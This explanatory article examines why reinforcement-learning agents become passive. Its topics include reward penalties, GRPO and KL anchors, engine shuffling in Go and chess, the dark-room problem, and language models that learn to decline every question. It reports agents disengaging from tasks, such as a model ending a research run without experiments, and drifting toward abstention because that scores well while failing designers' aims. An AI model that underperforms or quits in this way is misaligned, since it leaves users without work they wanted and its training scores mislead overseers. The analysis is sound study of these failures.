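# Do trained AI agents drift into passivity, and does further training remove it?

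## What counts as passivity, and how training shapes an agent

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent attempts a task, a scoring rule gives the attempt a number, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robots and, increasingly, language models that browse the web, write code and operate other software. Some agents trained this way end up doing very little, and the question is whether further training removes that passivity, leaves it unchanged or causes it. For example, in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model a point for each right answer, a penalty for each wrong one and zero for declining. Within ten training steps, the model had almost stopped answering questions that it could still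 get right.

### How a score changes behaviour

An agent's policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, an action is the next word or piece of a word. Actions can also be defined more coarsely, as whole replies or calls to a tool such as a search engine. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task. The training reward is the score that training raises, and someone has to specify it. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, contrasts this with an economist's "utility", which the analyst has to infer from people's choices.

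Most training of language models by reward uses a policy gradient. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, builds the method up from one update rule, which for present purposes reads:

Δθ ∝ A · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ is the network's weights and πθ(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in situation s. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. A is the advantage, which measures how much better the action or rollout scored than a baseline, often the average score. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

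Two features of this rule matter for passivity. First, it evaluates each score relative to other scores, so if an agent that usually scores −3 gets 0 by doing nothing, the rule strongly reinforces doing nothing. Second, it adjusts the policy using only actions the agent took, so an action with a probability of one in a million has almost no effect on training, however well it would have scored.

Until about 2024, developers taught language models to use tools mainly through prompting and imitation of recorded examples. They later turned to reinforcement learning because fixed examples often gave too little help with exploration, recovery from errors and long tasks, according to *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). The usual algorithm is now group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems. *The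 Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it as fast becoming the standard for agents. The trainer samples several attempts at the same task, called rollouts, and scores them. It then calculates each rollout's advantage by subtracting the group's mean from its score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The group's mean serves as the baseline, which older methods train an extra network to estimate. If one rollout of four succeeds (scores 1, 0, 0, 0), the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

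If all four rollouts fail, or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from the group. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* (2026) gives the probability of such a group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the task's success rate and G is the number of rollouts. With eight rollouts and a success rate of one in twenty, about two groups in three are uninformative.

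Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over actions. A policy that chooses between two actions has an entropy of one bit when the odds are even and about 0.08 bits when they are 99 to 1. Training that keeps rewarding the same actions lowers entropy, and a low-entropy policy rarely tries new actions it could learn from. Trainers watch for this drop in long runs. *Frontier Learning* (2026) describes two countermeasures, used only in runs of 500 steps: a looser limit on how far one update may raise an action's probability, and a small KL anchor.

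The KL anchor is a penalty for moving away from the model that training started from. (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two probability distributions.) The trainer keeps a frozen copy of the starting model, π_ref, and maximizes

reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the pull. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course based on the textbook, gives the policy that does best by this combined score: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each output by e^(reward/β), and rescale. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, one extra point of reward in this formula multiplies an output's relative probability by about seventy billion. An anchor of that strength can slow a drift, but it hardly forbids one.

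Many current agents are trained without this penalty. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, most training on human preferences still uses it as of 2026, but Lambert lists GLM-5 and Kimi K3 among the agent models whose makers dropped it. In his group's recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered reward, and the group set the penalty's weight, β, to zero. Keeping the penalty doesn't guarantee a good result either. In *Where to Look* (2026), models trained with GRPO had to move through a scene to reach a given viewpoint. Their success rate fell from 24.8% before reinforcement learning to 15.0% at β = 0.05 and to 9.4% at β = 0.01, and they also got worse at judging when to stop.

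### Four conditions that are easy to confuse

Passivity means acting less than the task calls for, whether by doing nothing, abstaining or waiting. Counting steps will not detect it reliably, because an agent can take many steps without getting anywhere. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a classification of failures in delegated work, has a category for agents that keep running or polling indefinitely without meaningful progress. Some tasks also call for inaction. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds an explicit "abstain" action to a language model's vocabulary, which ends the answer and triggers a fallback such as a refusal or a referral elsewhere. A model that abstains only on questions it would have got wrong is not being passive.

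Disengagement means withdrawing from a task already begun, by stopping early or contributing little. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a research task in which the model qwen3.7-max wrote up a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping, and ended the run after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had run no experiment and received zero reward. In much of the software that runs such agents, stopping requires no special command. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026) quotes the documentation of OpenAI's and Anthropic's agent kits, where a run normally ends as soon as the model produces output without a tool call. The policy therefore has some probability of stopping, which training can raise or lower.

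Passivity and disengagement often occur together, but either can occur without the other. An agent that declines a task at the outset is passive, but it hasn't disengaged because it never started. If an agent discovers halfway through a task that the database it needs does not exist and hands the job back, it has disengaged without being passive, since it did everything the task allowed.

Stagnation is performance that stops improving although better performance is possible. An agent can stagnate without being idle. For example, a chess program might play every game to the end but keep the same rating for a month because it practises only against copies of itself, which share its blind spots. It may well improve if it practises against stronger opponents, which would mean that its network was not what held it back.

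Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning from new data. *AltNet* (2025) counts it as lost when training can no longer improve the network as effectively as it would a freshly initialized one. Plasticity is separate from how active the agent is. A walking robot may cover ground all day at the best speed its body allows, neither passive nor stagnating, while its network has become too rigid to adapt when the floor changes. An agent can also be passive while its network is still able to learn. Suppose a trading program's simulator mistakenly charges ten times the real fee, so the program learns to sit out trades that its owner wants. If the fee is corrected and training resumes, the program can learn to trade again, provided that it still tries a trade occasionally.

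These conditions differ by definition, but one may contribute to another. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that how widely a policy varied its actions significantly affected how much plasticity its network lost.

### Wasteful by whose goal?

A goal-inefficient disposition is a stable tendency that makes an agent do worse by a stated goal. One unlucky run does not count as one. The goal has to be stated because the same tendency can make an agent do much worse by one goal and better by another. A trained agent can be judged by at least three goals: the training reward, the designers' intention, and whatever goal the agent itself has.

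Passivity is easiest to judge by the training reward, and sometimes mathematics settles the question. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) considers an agent that can act in the world or take "thought" actions, which change only its internal state and earn no reward. Each step of delay multiplies the value of later reward by a discount factor γ, so k thoughts in a row multiply it by γ^k. At γ = 0.9, three thoughts reduce the value of what follows by about 27%. An optimal policy therefore never thinks, because thinking would only delay its reward. The proof doesn't cover agents that still make mistakes, which could gain more from a better choice than they lose by the delay.

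A badly chosen number can make the reward conflict with what the designers want. *Knowing When to Quit* gives a fixed reward, above 0 and at most 1, for abstaining. Suppose a team uses this scheme to train a program that repairs software bugs, with a reward of 0.3 for abstaining and 1 for a repair, and the program can fix one hard bug in five. Giving up on a hard bug earns 0.3, while persisting earns 0.2 on average, so stopping early is efficient by the training reward, and training will strengthen it. But the team runs the program overnight on idle machines and wants every repair it can get. For the team, stopping early is a waste because it loses one repair for every five hard bugs.

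Judged by the agent's own goal, stopping early is wasteful if the agent pursues working code, but not if it pursues its score. Nobody wrote this goal down, so an observer has to infer it from behaviour, much as Rawat's economist infers utility, and some policies may have no real goal. The general claim that training eliminates wasteful dispositions is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whose goal is used to judge waste.

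### Three diagnostic questions

The effect of further training on a passive agent depends largely on whether the passivity lowers training reward, whether training produces examples of better behavior, and whether the network can still change.

If the passivity does not lower training reward, more of the same training will keep it or deepen it, and the remedy is a different reward. An agent's behaviour alone can mislead about whether the reward is at fault. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a set of teaching exercises, places an agent in a small simulated world with a goal and some pits, and has students raise the reward for ending in a pit to +5. The agent then ended in a pit in all ten runs, although the exact solution shows that the best policy under the edited reward was still to walk to the goal, for a value of 6.38 against about 4.0 for a pit. The pit was closer to the start and ended the attempt,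 so the agent rarely got far enough to learn what the goal was worth.

A behaviour that would earn more reward must appear in the rollouts before training can strengthen it. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how often it must appear. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games in which a key usually opens a chest, sometimes jams, and in a few games never works, so after two failures a hammer is the better choice. They controlled how often the games showed a player switching to the hammer, then trained the models further with a form of GRPO. When the switch appeared in at most one of every 232 such decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Because the key kept earning reward, this further training cut the hammer's already low probability by between a quarter and a half.

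The number of groups in which at least one attempt could be expected to switch and win predicted whether a run would learn the switch. With about 10 such groups, a run had a 10% chance of learning it. The chance rose to 50% with about 35 groups and 90% with about 80. When the researchers raised the training budget four- to eightfold, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that no run had learned before. The same training deepened the fault on a small budget but usually removed it on a large one. Trainers can also direct more of the budget to tasks that agents keep failing. *Knowledge in the Harness, Reliability in the Weights* describes giving 16 rollouts to each task that had failed every earlier trial. Of the 112 tasks that had failed four times out of four, 70 then produced a group with both successes and failures.

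The agent does not need an example for every case. In one run by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, the agent never tried the alternative tool on one of the nine obstacles, but its probability of switching there still rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general habit from the other eight. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) reports a consistent result. Its trained agents kept outperforming their starting models even as both got more attempts at each task, which suggests that training over many turns can reach solutions that repeated sampling of the starting model does not easily find.

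Good examples are of little use to a network that can no longer learn from them. Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, test for this directly. They take the network at some point in training, ask it to match its own current outputs shifted by random amounts, train it on that for a fixed number of steps, and compute

plasticity = (error before − error after) / error before

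A network whose error falls from 0.50 to 0.10 scores 0.8, and one whose error falls only to 0.45 scores 0.1. The test involves no reward or exploration, so it can distinguish a network that cannot learn from one that has had nothing to learn from. This distinction mattered in the paper's experiments, which used simulated walking and running bodies with noise added to their sensors and movements. In the hardest settings, runaway estimates of future reward were the main cause of failure, and gradual loss of plasticity was secondary.

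## When doing little earns the most reward

Suppose each attempt at a task subtracts 0.05 from an agent's reward, success adds 1, failure adds nothing, and doing nothing scores 0. An attempt that succeeds with probability p is then worth p − 0.05 on average. An unskilled agent that succeeds one time in fifty (p = 0.02) loses 0.03 per attempt and does better by doing nothing, while a skilled one that succeeds nine times in ten gains 0.85. When p is below 0.05, a policy gradient makes attempts rarer because they score worse on average than doing nothing.

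Idling is a local optimum for the unskilled agent, meaning that no small change to its policy would raise its score, although a very different policy would. If the agent attempts the task with probability a, its average score is a × (p − 0.05). Starting from a = 0 and p = 0.02, a small increase in activity (a) lowers the score, and a small increase in skill (p) leaves it at zero because the agent never attempts the task. Reaching 0.85 requires a large increase in both.

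Over the agent's whole working life, idling earns less than practising. If a thousand attempts at p = 0.02 were enough to make the agent skilled, it would lose 30 points during practice, and 36 skilled attempts would make up that loss. The update rule ignores this later gain because it gives attempts no credit for the skill they would build.

A designer can lower the penalty for an attempt to 0.01, which makes even the unskilled agent's attempts worth +0.01. Or the designer can keep the penalty and first use easier tasks or recorded examples to raise the agent's success rate above 5%. Above that rate, the same training encourages attempts instead of suppressing them.

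### Stopping when every step costs something

Most tasks take many steps, and the choice between going on and giving up returns at each one. Suppose each step costs c, finishing pays R, and the next step has a chance h of finishing the task. If h stays the same however long the agent has worked, the agent should continue as long as

h × R > c

With a reward of R = 1 for finishing the job and a penalty of c = 0.01 per step, another step is worth taking if it has a better than 1% chance of finishing the job. If that chance changes from step to step, a step with a lower chance can still be worth taking because later steps may have a higher one. The agent should then continue if the expected reward from some number of further steps exceeds their expected total penalty.

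An agent can learn this rule perfectly and still give up too early on other tasks. Suppose nine out of ten training tasks finish by step 20 and the rest are broken and never finish. An agent that reaches step 20 without finishing must have a broken task, so stopping there is the best policy under the training reward. Users then give the agent tasks that take 60 steps. By the same scoring rule, finishing one would earn 1 − 0.60 = 0.40, but the agent stops at step 20 and earns −0.20. More training on the short tasks would only make it stop at step 20 more reliably. To correct this, the training set would have to include long tasks and some way for the agent to tell them from broken ones.

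A length penalty likewise reduces the reward for each additional word. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) reports an Amazon scientist's view that too much pressure to be brief makes models do less than users ask.

A cost can also suit easy tasks and be wrong for hard ones. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, make this argument about language models that can call a search engine or run Python code. Models trained only for success may call tools even for trivial arithmetic. A uniform charge per call discourages that, but it may also discourage calls on questions that the model can't answer alone. Their method therefore scales the charge to the difficulty of the question. The trainer samples 16 attempts at each question, at least two of them without tools, and takes the share that fail as the difficulty, d. It then multiplies each attempt's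 reward by

d + (1 − d) × e^(−β × extra calls)

The extra calls are those beyond the fewest that any correct attempt used, and β sets how strong the penalty is. If an attempt makes enough extra calls to bring the exponential term down to 0.5, it keeps about 56% of its reward on a question that 14 of the 16 attempts get right, and about 94% on a question that only two get right.

On four benchmarks that require looking up facts, this method raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score to 51.6, compared with 46.8 for plain GRPO, and calls per question fell from 2.87 to 2.08. In mathematics, the score rose from 60.2 to 63.5 while calls hardly changed. The main comparisons leave out the uniform-penalty method that the paper criticizes, and the new method also changes how much weight individual words get in training. The results are good evidence that a selective penalty can work, but they don't measure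 how much harm a uniform one does.

An agent that loses points at every step can also limit its losses by ending the attempt early. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a simulated robot arm that must reach a goal among pillars. At every step, its reward subtracts the distance to the goal and a constant penalty. In preliminary runs, hitting a pillar ended the attempt, and a policy trained without the paper's safety term collapsed to a 100% collision rate. The paper treats this as a failure to learn. The form of the reward suggests a possible reason, since an early crash avoids all later losses. In the main experiments, the arm could pass through a pillar and continue, with a penalty of 0.2 per step.

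### Penalties that leave an agent idle

Safety penalties fall mostly on activity, because an agent that does nothing rarely breaks anything. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot hand to turn a pen to a given orientation without dropping it. They used constrained policy optimization to maximize reward while trying to keep the expected number of drops per attempt below a limit. As they lowered the limit, the hand dropped the pen less often but also got worse at the task. At a limit of 0.01, or roughly one drop per hundred attempts, it learned nothing about the task and didn't move.

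The researchers dealt with the idleness by setting the limit at 0.1. To make the hand safer and more capable at that setting, they trained a second network on the agent's recent experience to estimate how many steps away a failure was, and added the estimate to the agent's inputs. Over five training runs, the average return rose from 4,154 to 7,176, and failures during training fell from 6,667 to 4,797. These figures don't show that the estimate would have got the motionless hand moving at 0.01, although the method did improve the trade-off between reward and failures when the researchers varied the limit.

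It is unclear whether staying still was the best the hand could do within its limit. If no policy that moved the hand could keep drops down to one in a hundred, then staying still was the right answer to the problem as the researchers had posed it. Mani and colleagues call it a local optimum and attribute it to early experience, when an untrained agent fails often, comes to overestimate the risk everywhere, and explores less.

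A simpler experiment supports the paper's explanation. An agent had to cross a small island to a goal without stepping into the water, which ended the attempt with a penalty. It had no action for standing still, so it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the 100-step limit. This was clearly not the best policy, since the agent could have reached the goal and earned a reward. Its value estimates were low for every square, whether near the water or not. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's inputs, it learned to reach the goal. They also tried resetting the network, a known remedy for learning too much from early experience, but this caused significantly more failures and didn't improve performance much.

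For a language model under heavy penalties, the safe option may be a trivial reply. *RLNVR* (2025) describes a model penalized in training for echoing text, repetition, lack of variety and empty replies. Useful output typically earned between 0.1 and 0.8, but several penalties could apply at once. The model fell back on copying, first from the prompt and then from the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), even though copying was also penalized. The remedy was to cut the penalties by 60–75%. The paper also recommends keeping the maximum total penalty below half the typical reward, but its numbers are a poor basis for an exact threshold, because it gives 0.85 both as the total penalty that overwhelmed the reward and as the maximum after the repair.

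A fixed penalty may be too weak at one stage of training and too strong at another. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes adapting the penalty during training, on the grounds that an overly strong incentive to avoid risk can produce policies that never reach the goal.

### Delay that costs nothing

An agent may also put off acting even when acting carries no penalty and is sure to succeed. Whether training discourages this depends on how timing affects the reward. If the discount factor γ is 1 and there is no deadline, a point earned 100 steps from now is worth as much as a point earned now. If γ is 0.99, its value now is 0.99^100, or about 0.37 points.

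Without a discount or a deadline, every rollout that eventually succeeds gets the same score, whether it took ten steps or a thousand. Acting promptly therefore earns no extra reward, and more training of the same kind creates no pressure to shorten or lengthen delays.

Discounting discourages delay, but it can also make long projects not worth starting. For example, an attempt might incur a penalty of 0.05 now and be certain to earn a reward of 1 after 400 steps. At γ = 0.99, that reward is worth only about 0.018 now, so the attempt is worth −0.03 to the nearest hundredth, the same as the unskilled agent's gamble.

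Many board-game programs learn only from whether they won, so delay and waste don't affect their reward. According to Pasqualini, Amato and colleagues (2022), DeepMind's AlphaZero may play moves in Go that give away points because it treats all winning final positions as equivalent. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by forty. Such a move need not make winning more likely than the alternatives would, only no less likely. Giving away points doesn't reduce the training reward, but it makes the program a poor guide for a student who wants to learn the best move.

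KataGo, the Go program introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), has a reward for the score as well. A win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and a final margin of x points adds

c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here b is the width of the board, and x₀ is the margin that the network predicts when the program starts to look ahead for its next move. The weight c was 0.5 for the first two days of the main training run and 0.4 after that. On a full-size board (b = 19) with c = 0.4, finishing five points above the prediction adds about 0.066, while one extra percentage point of winning probability adds 0.02. The program can therefore give up to about three percentage points of winning probability to gain five more points on the board. The curve flattens far from x₀, which limits the value of chasing large but unlikely gains.

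According to the paper, KataGo's developers added the score term to make the program more useful for analysing human games and for handicap games. The term also let the network learn from positions where the winner was already clear. Partly for this reason, the developers had KataGo play its training games to the end, where AlphaZero would have resigned.

Users of Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, saw a stranger version of the same indifference. In *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?*, a discussion on a computer-chess forum, someone who ran version 0.24.1 found it far superior to the rival engine Stockfish 11 in the middle of the game. In won endgames, however, it sacrificed pieces for nothing and played well only when the fifty-move rule was about to apply. That rule lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a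 pawn move, so the program began to make progress roughly when further delay would have lost it the win. In *Leela endgame training?*, another user complained that the program played a basic queen ending "in a completely aimless manner", even with access to tables of solved endgames.

These are individual users' observations, but the developers also knew about the problem and called it "shuffling". In version 0.25, Lc0 (2020) added support for a "moves left head", an extra output of the network. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) explains that it predicts how many plies (single moves by one player) remain in the game. Counting all wins the same gives no advantage to quicker ones, but the program can use this prediction to choose the shorter of two winning routes. The developers also planned to use it when generating training games, hoping the network would learn not to shuffle even without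 the extra help. The release notes give no measurements of either effect.

### The dark-room problem

In the cases so far, idleness was a side effect of a reward meant for something else. The dark-room problem concerns a goal that seems to recommend idleness directly. According to the free-energy principle, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, living things act so as to minimize surprise. (Strictly, they minimize free energy, a quantity that is never smaller than the surprise.) Surprise here is a technical term for how improbable a sensation s is under the agent's model m of the world:

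surprise = −log p(s | m)

Very little happens in a dark, silent room, so an agent that minimizes surprise should apparently find one and stay there, but animals generally don't. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) discuss this puzzle in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist (Friston), an information theorist (Thornton) and a philosopher (Clark).

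Friston replies that the puzzle comes from confusing two quantities. One is H(s), the variability of the sensations, which is lowest in the dark. The other is H(s | m), the average surprise given the agent's model, which can be high in the dark if the model predicts something else. For example, an agent's model might give darkness a probability of 1% and divide the rest equally among eight lit scenes. Each moment of darkness then carries 6.6 bits of surprise, while a lit scene carries about 3, so the agent reduces its surprise by leaving the dark. An animal that evolved in caves has a different model and would stay, and Friston points out that such animals exist.

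Thornton objects that everything now depends on where the model comes from. He imagines four camera robots in a football stadium that all minimize surprise but assign probabilities differently. When a pink blob appears, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the image, another does nothing, and a third wanders off and finds a tartan flag to look at. The fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. If minimizing surprise is compatible with all four behaviors, it predicts very little on its own.

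Friston answers that selection would favour whichever of these robots has the model with the lowest average free energy in that environment. Clark agrees that a dark room doesn't attract creatures like us. But he doubts that the principle by itself explains how we came to be that way, since much of the human mind may be due to accidents of evolution and culture.

Sun and Firestone renewed the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020). They argue that hunger doesn't solve it, because growing hunger in a dark room is easy to predict. A thirsty agent that expects to drink can remove the mismatch between expectation and experience by finding water, or by no longer expecting to drink, which may be easier. Friston's reply seems to need expectations that experience can't revise. If theorists may add whatever expectations they need, such as "I don't linger in dark rooms", they can explain any behaviour.

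Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark, in *Controlled Optimism*, answer that some of these expectations are innate and held with great confidence. A starving animal's model may go on predicting normal blood sugar, so the animal looks for food to make the prediction come true. The three authors also say the theory is testable because, once researchers specify an organism, its surroundings and its initial expectations, everything else has to follow from minimizing long-term error. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020), in *Curious Inferences*, instead argue that minimizing error over the long term requires curious actions, which lead the agent out of the room. This answer works well for an unfamiliar room but less well for one the agent has already explored. Sun and Firestone had also argued that people do many things, such as dancing or riding rollercoasters, that don't obviously improve their predictions.

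The dispute continues in *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, Lundh's (2026) review of a book on the theory. Lundh notes that the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith has repeated the objection, but sides with Friston, arguing that a person's model contains preferences as well as predictions, including a preference for light.

This defence works, but it depends on the agent having some expectations that training can't revise. If training only reduced prediction error and could revise every expectation, an agent that stayed in the dark would soon come to expect darkness, and its surprise would fall towards zero. It would leave only if certain expectations were held fixed or it were rewarded for exploring. Evolution has done this in animals, and Friston counts evolution as free-energy minimization on a longer timescale. An engineer would have to choose which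 expectations to fix, which is much the same as choosing a reward.

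## How inaction removes the learning signal against it

Correcting the reward may not be enough to make an idle agent act. Suppose an agent learned to do nothing when acting lost it points, and its designers then change the reward so that acting gains points. Training can reinforce acting only when the agent tries it, which it now hardly ever does. The agent may therefore stay idle for a very long time, even though idling is no longer a local optimum.

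### The two-action case

Suppose the agent either acts, which earns D points on average, or does nothing, which earns zero. Its network outputs a number v, and the agent acts with probability

p = sigmoid(v) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

At v = 0 it acts half the time, at v = −4.6 one time in a hundred, and at v = −13.8 one time in a million. Its average reward is pD, and a policy gradient moves v in proportion to the slope of that average:

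dv/dt = p(1 − p)D

Here t is training time, the number of updates multiplied by their step size. The advantage-based update rule gives the same result. When the agent acts, it scores (1 − p)D above its average, and the gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p. When it does nothing, it scores pD below its average, and the gradient is −p. Multiplying each difference by its gradient and weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives p(1 − p)²D + p²(1 − p)D, which equals p(1 − p)D.

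The time needed to climb from a starting probability p to one half is

T = (1/D) × [(1 − p)/p − p/(1 − p) + 2 ln((1 − p)/p)]

For small p, the climb takes roughly 1/(pD) time units. With D = 1, it takes about 108 units from p = 0.01 and about 1,000,000 from p = 0.000001. Making the reward ten times larger shortens the longer climb only to about 100,000 units.

The equation also describes how the agent became idle. If acting loses a point (D = −1), p falls roughly as 1/t, so after a million units of training it is near one in a million. If acting then starts to earn a point, p takes about another million units to recover, or ten million if acting earns only a tenth of a point. More training does remove this passivity, but it takes longer if the agent has spent longer learning to be passive.

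In practice, the agent learns only from the rare groups of rollouts that contain an attempt. With eight rollouts per group and p = 0.000001, that is about one group in 125,000, and most training budgets would run out before one appeared.

Training the agent on someone else's actions avoids the problem. If a trainer shows the agent a recording of someone acting and raises the log-probability of that action, the slope is 1 − p, which is close to 1 when the action's probability p is small.

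| Starting probability of acting | Time to reach one half by reward (D = 1) | Time to reach one half by imitation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 108 | 5.6 |
| 0.0001 | 10,017 | 10.2 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,027 | 14.8 |

### Earlier theory of slow policy gradients

The same thing happens with more than two actions. A softmax policy, the usual kind, turns one number per action into probabilities. The gradient for each number is the action's probability times the gap between its reward and the policy's average reward. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that in a one-step problem the shortfall from the best possible reward after t updates is at most 1/(c²t), where c is the lowest probability the best action has during training. The guarantee therefore weakens quickly as that probability falls.

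In the paper's example, a policy chooses among three actions worth 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When their starting probabilities were 5%, 1% and 94%, the policy was close to the best one after 100 updates. When the first two probabilities were swapped, it took more than 7,000. The 0.9 action was then more common than the best action, so its probability grew first. Once it dominated, the best action was both rare and only slightly better than the average.

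A balanced start does not guarantee speed either. In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) built a chain of situations with at most three actions in each, and gave the learner exact gradients and equal starting probabilities. Learning each main situation took at least roughly the 1.5th power of the time needed for the one two places earlier. If one took 1,000 updates, the one two places later would take about 32,000, and the one two places after that about 5.6 million. The chain was designed as a worst case, but it shows that a method proven to reach the best policy eventually can still be extremely slow. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023) draws the same contrast.

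Li and colleagues contrast this with the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update to compensate for flat regions. In the two-action case, the rescaling cancels p(1 − p) and leaves dv/dt = D, so the climb from one in a million takes about 14 units. They suggest this helps explain why proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method they count as a relative of the natural gradient, works well in practice.

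For language models, PPO offers less protection than that suggests. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that both the expected gradient for a prompt and PPO's gradient approach zero when the rewards of the model's possible outputs hardly vary, whether those rewards are uniformly good or uniformly bad. In a simplified linear model, they also proved that learning by reward takes time proportional to at least 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the reward, while imitation takes at most time proportional to ln(1/s). In the two-action case with D = 1, s² is p(1 − p), which matches the pattern in the table.

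The researchers ruled out a lack of exploration as the explanation for the slow learning by using classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the gradient exactly. On examples where the model had first learned to favour only wrong labels, reward training still failed to reach a high score in a reasonable time, while imitation reached one quickly.

They also tested remedies on language models. On NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, reward training alone reached a training reward of 0.10. Higher learning rates, more random sampling and an entropy bonus all did worse. A phase of imitation training beforehand raised the reward to 0.54. A shorter phase, with 40% of the usual steps and 1% of the examples, still gave 96% of the full phase's reward. These models are old and small, but the finding matches the prediction from the two-action case that useful outputs must become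 likely enough before reward training can reinforce them.

### When a penalty for errors stops a model answering

In these examples the agent is already near inaction when the trouble starts. Che and colleagues show how a common reward can drive a language model there from a normal start. The model earns +1 for a right answer, −L for a wrong one and 0 for declining. If it would be right with probability q, answering is worth

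q − L(1 − q)

on average. This is positive when q is above L/(1 + L), so a rational agent answers above that threshold and declines below it. At L = 4.5, the threshold is about 82%.

They prove that gradient training can instead drift towards declining everything if three conditions hold. Answering every question must lose points on average over the training mixture. Declining must be an action the model chooses during training. Decisions on different questions must depend on shared parameters through a bounded confidence signal. Training against answering hard questions therefore also makes the model answer fewer easy ones. If every question had its own parameter v, the model would settle close to the rational rule.

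For example, let L be 4.5, and suppose that 80% of the training questions are hard, with the model able to answer them correctly 25% of the time, and the other 20% are easy, with the model able to answer them correctly 95% of the time. The model loses an average of 3.13 points on each hard question it answers and gains an average of 0.73 on each easy one. Its average score per question is −2.36 if it answers everything, 0 if it declines everything, and +0.15 if it answers only the easy questions.

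A model that drifts from answering everything to declining everything improves its mean reward by 2.36 points and ends only 0.15 short of the maximum. This looks like success on a training chart, and a trainer would see the drift only by also plotting the answer rate. In the two-action case, the average loss is p|D| and p falls roughly as 1/(|D|t), so mean reward approaches zero from below as −1/t. Che and colleagues derive the same law, up to logarithmic factors, for their model with shared parameters.

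### Why the KL anchor gives way

The KL anchor looks like a safeguard here because the starting model answers most questions. But with the anchor included, the equation for a single decision becomes

dv/dt = p(1 − p) × [D − β(v − v₀)]

where v₀ is the starting model's value of v. The factor p(1 − p) multiplies the anchor's pull as well as the reward's push, so both fade as answering stops.

Suppose the model answered 88% of the time at the start (v₀ = 2) and now answers once in 50,000 times (v = −10.8). With β = 0.001, the anchor contributes about +0.013 inside the brackets. If the score contributes −2.36, as in the mixture above, the anchor is nearly 200 times too weak to cancel it. The factor outside the brackets also shrinks both contributions to almost nothing.

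The total KL penalty for declining everything is also small, at β × ln(1/(1 − 0.88)), or about 0.002 points, while declining avoids a loss of 2.36 points. Che and colleagues calculate that β would have to exceed about 0.12 for declining everything to stop scoring higher than a starting model of this kind. Typical values run from 0.001 to 0.05. An entropy bonus fades in the same way. A KL penalty measured in the opposite direction would not fade, because it grows without limit as the probability of answering approaches zero.

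When answers are rare, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. If one rollout in a group of eight answers wrongly and the other seven decline, the wrong answer's advantage is −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 4.5. A lone right answer gets +2.65. A penalty of 4.5 therefore effectively becomes 1, which lowers the threshold for answering from 82% to 50%. On questions the model gets right between 50% and 82% of the time, GRPO then encourages rare answers that the scoring rule was supposed to discourage.

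Some trainers discard the uninformative groups and sample again. This doesn't help, because each update is stronger but takes proportionally more rollouts, so the collapse per rollout stays the same.

### The collapse in language models

Che and colleagues tested the theory by training all the weights of Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions. The model usually got about 80% of these questions wrong, and it got the other 20% right at least 90% of the time. Its first output had to be one of two words, one for answering and one for declining, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that it would answer. To rule out GRPO's division by the standard deviation as the cause of the result, they used a baseline method without that step.

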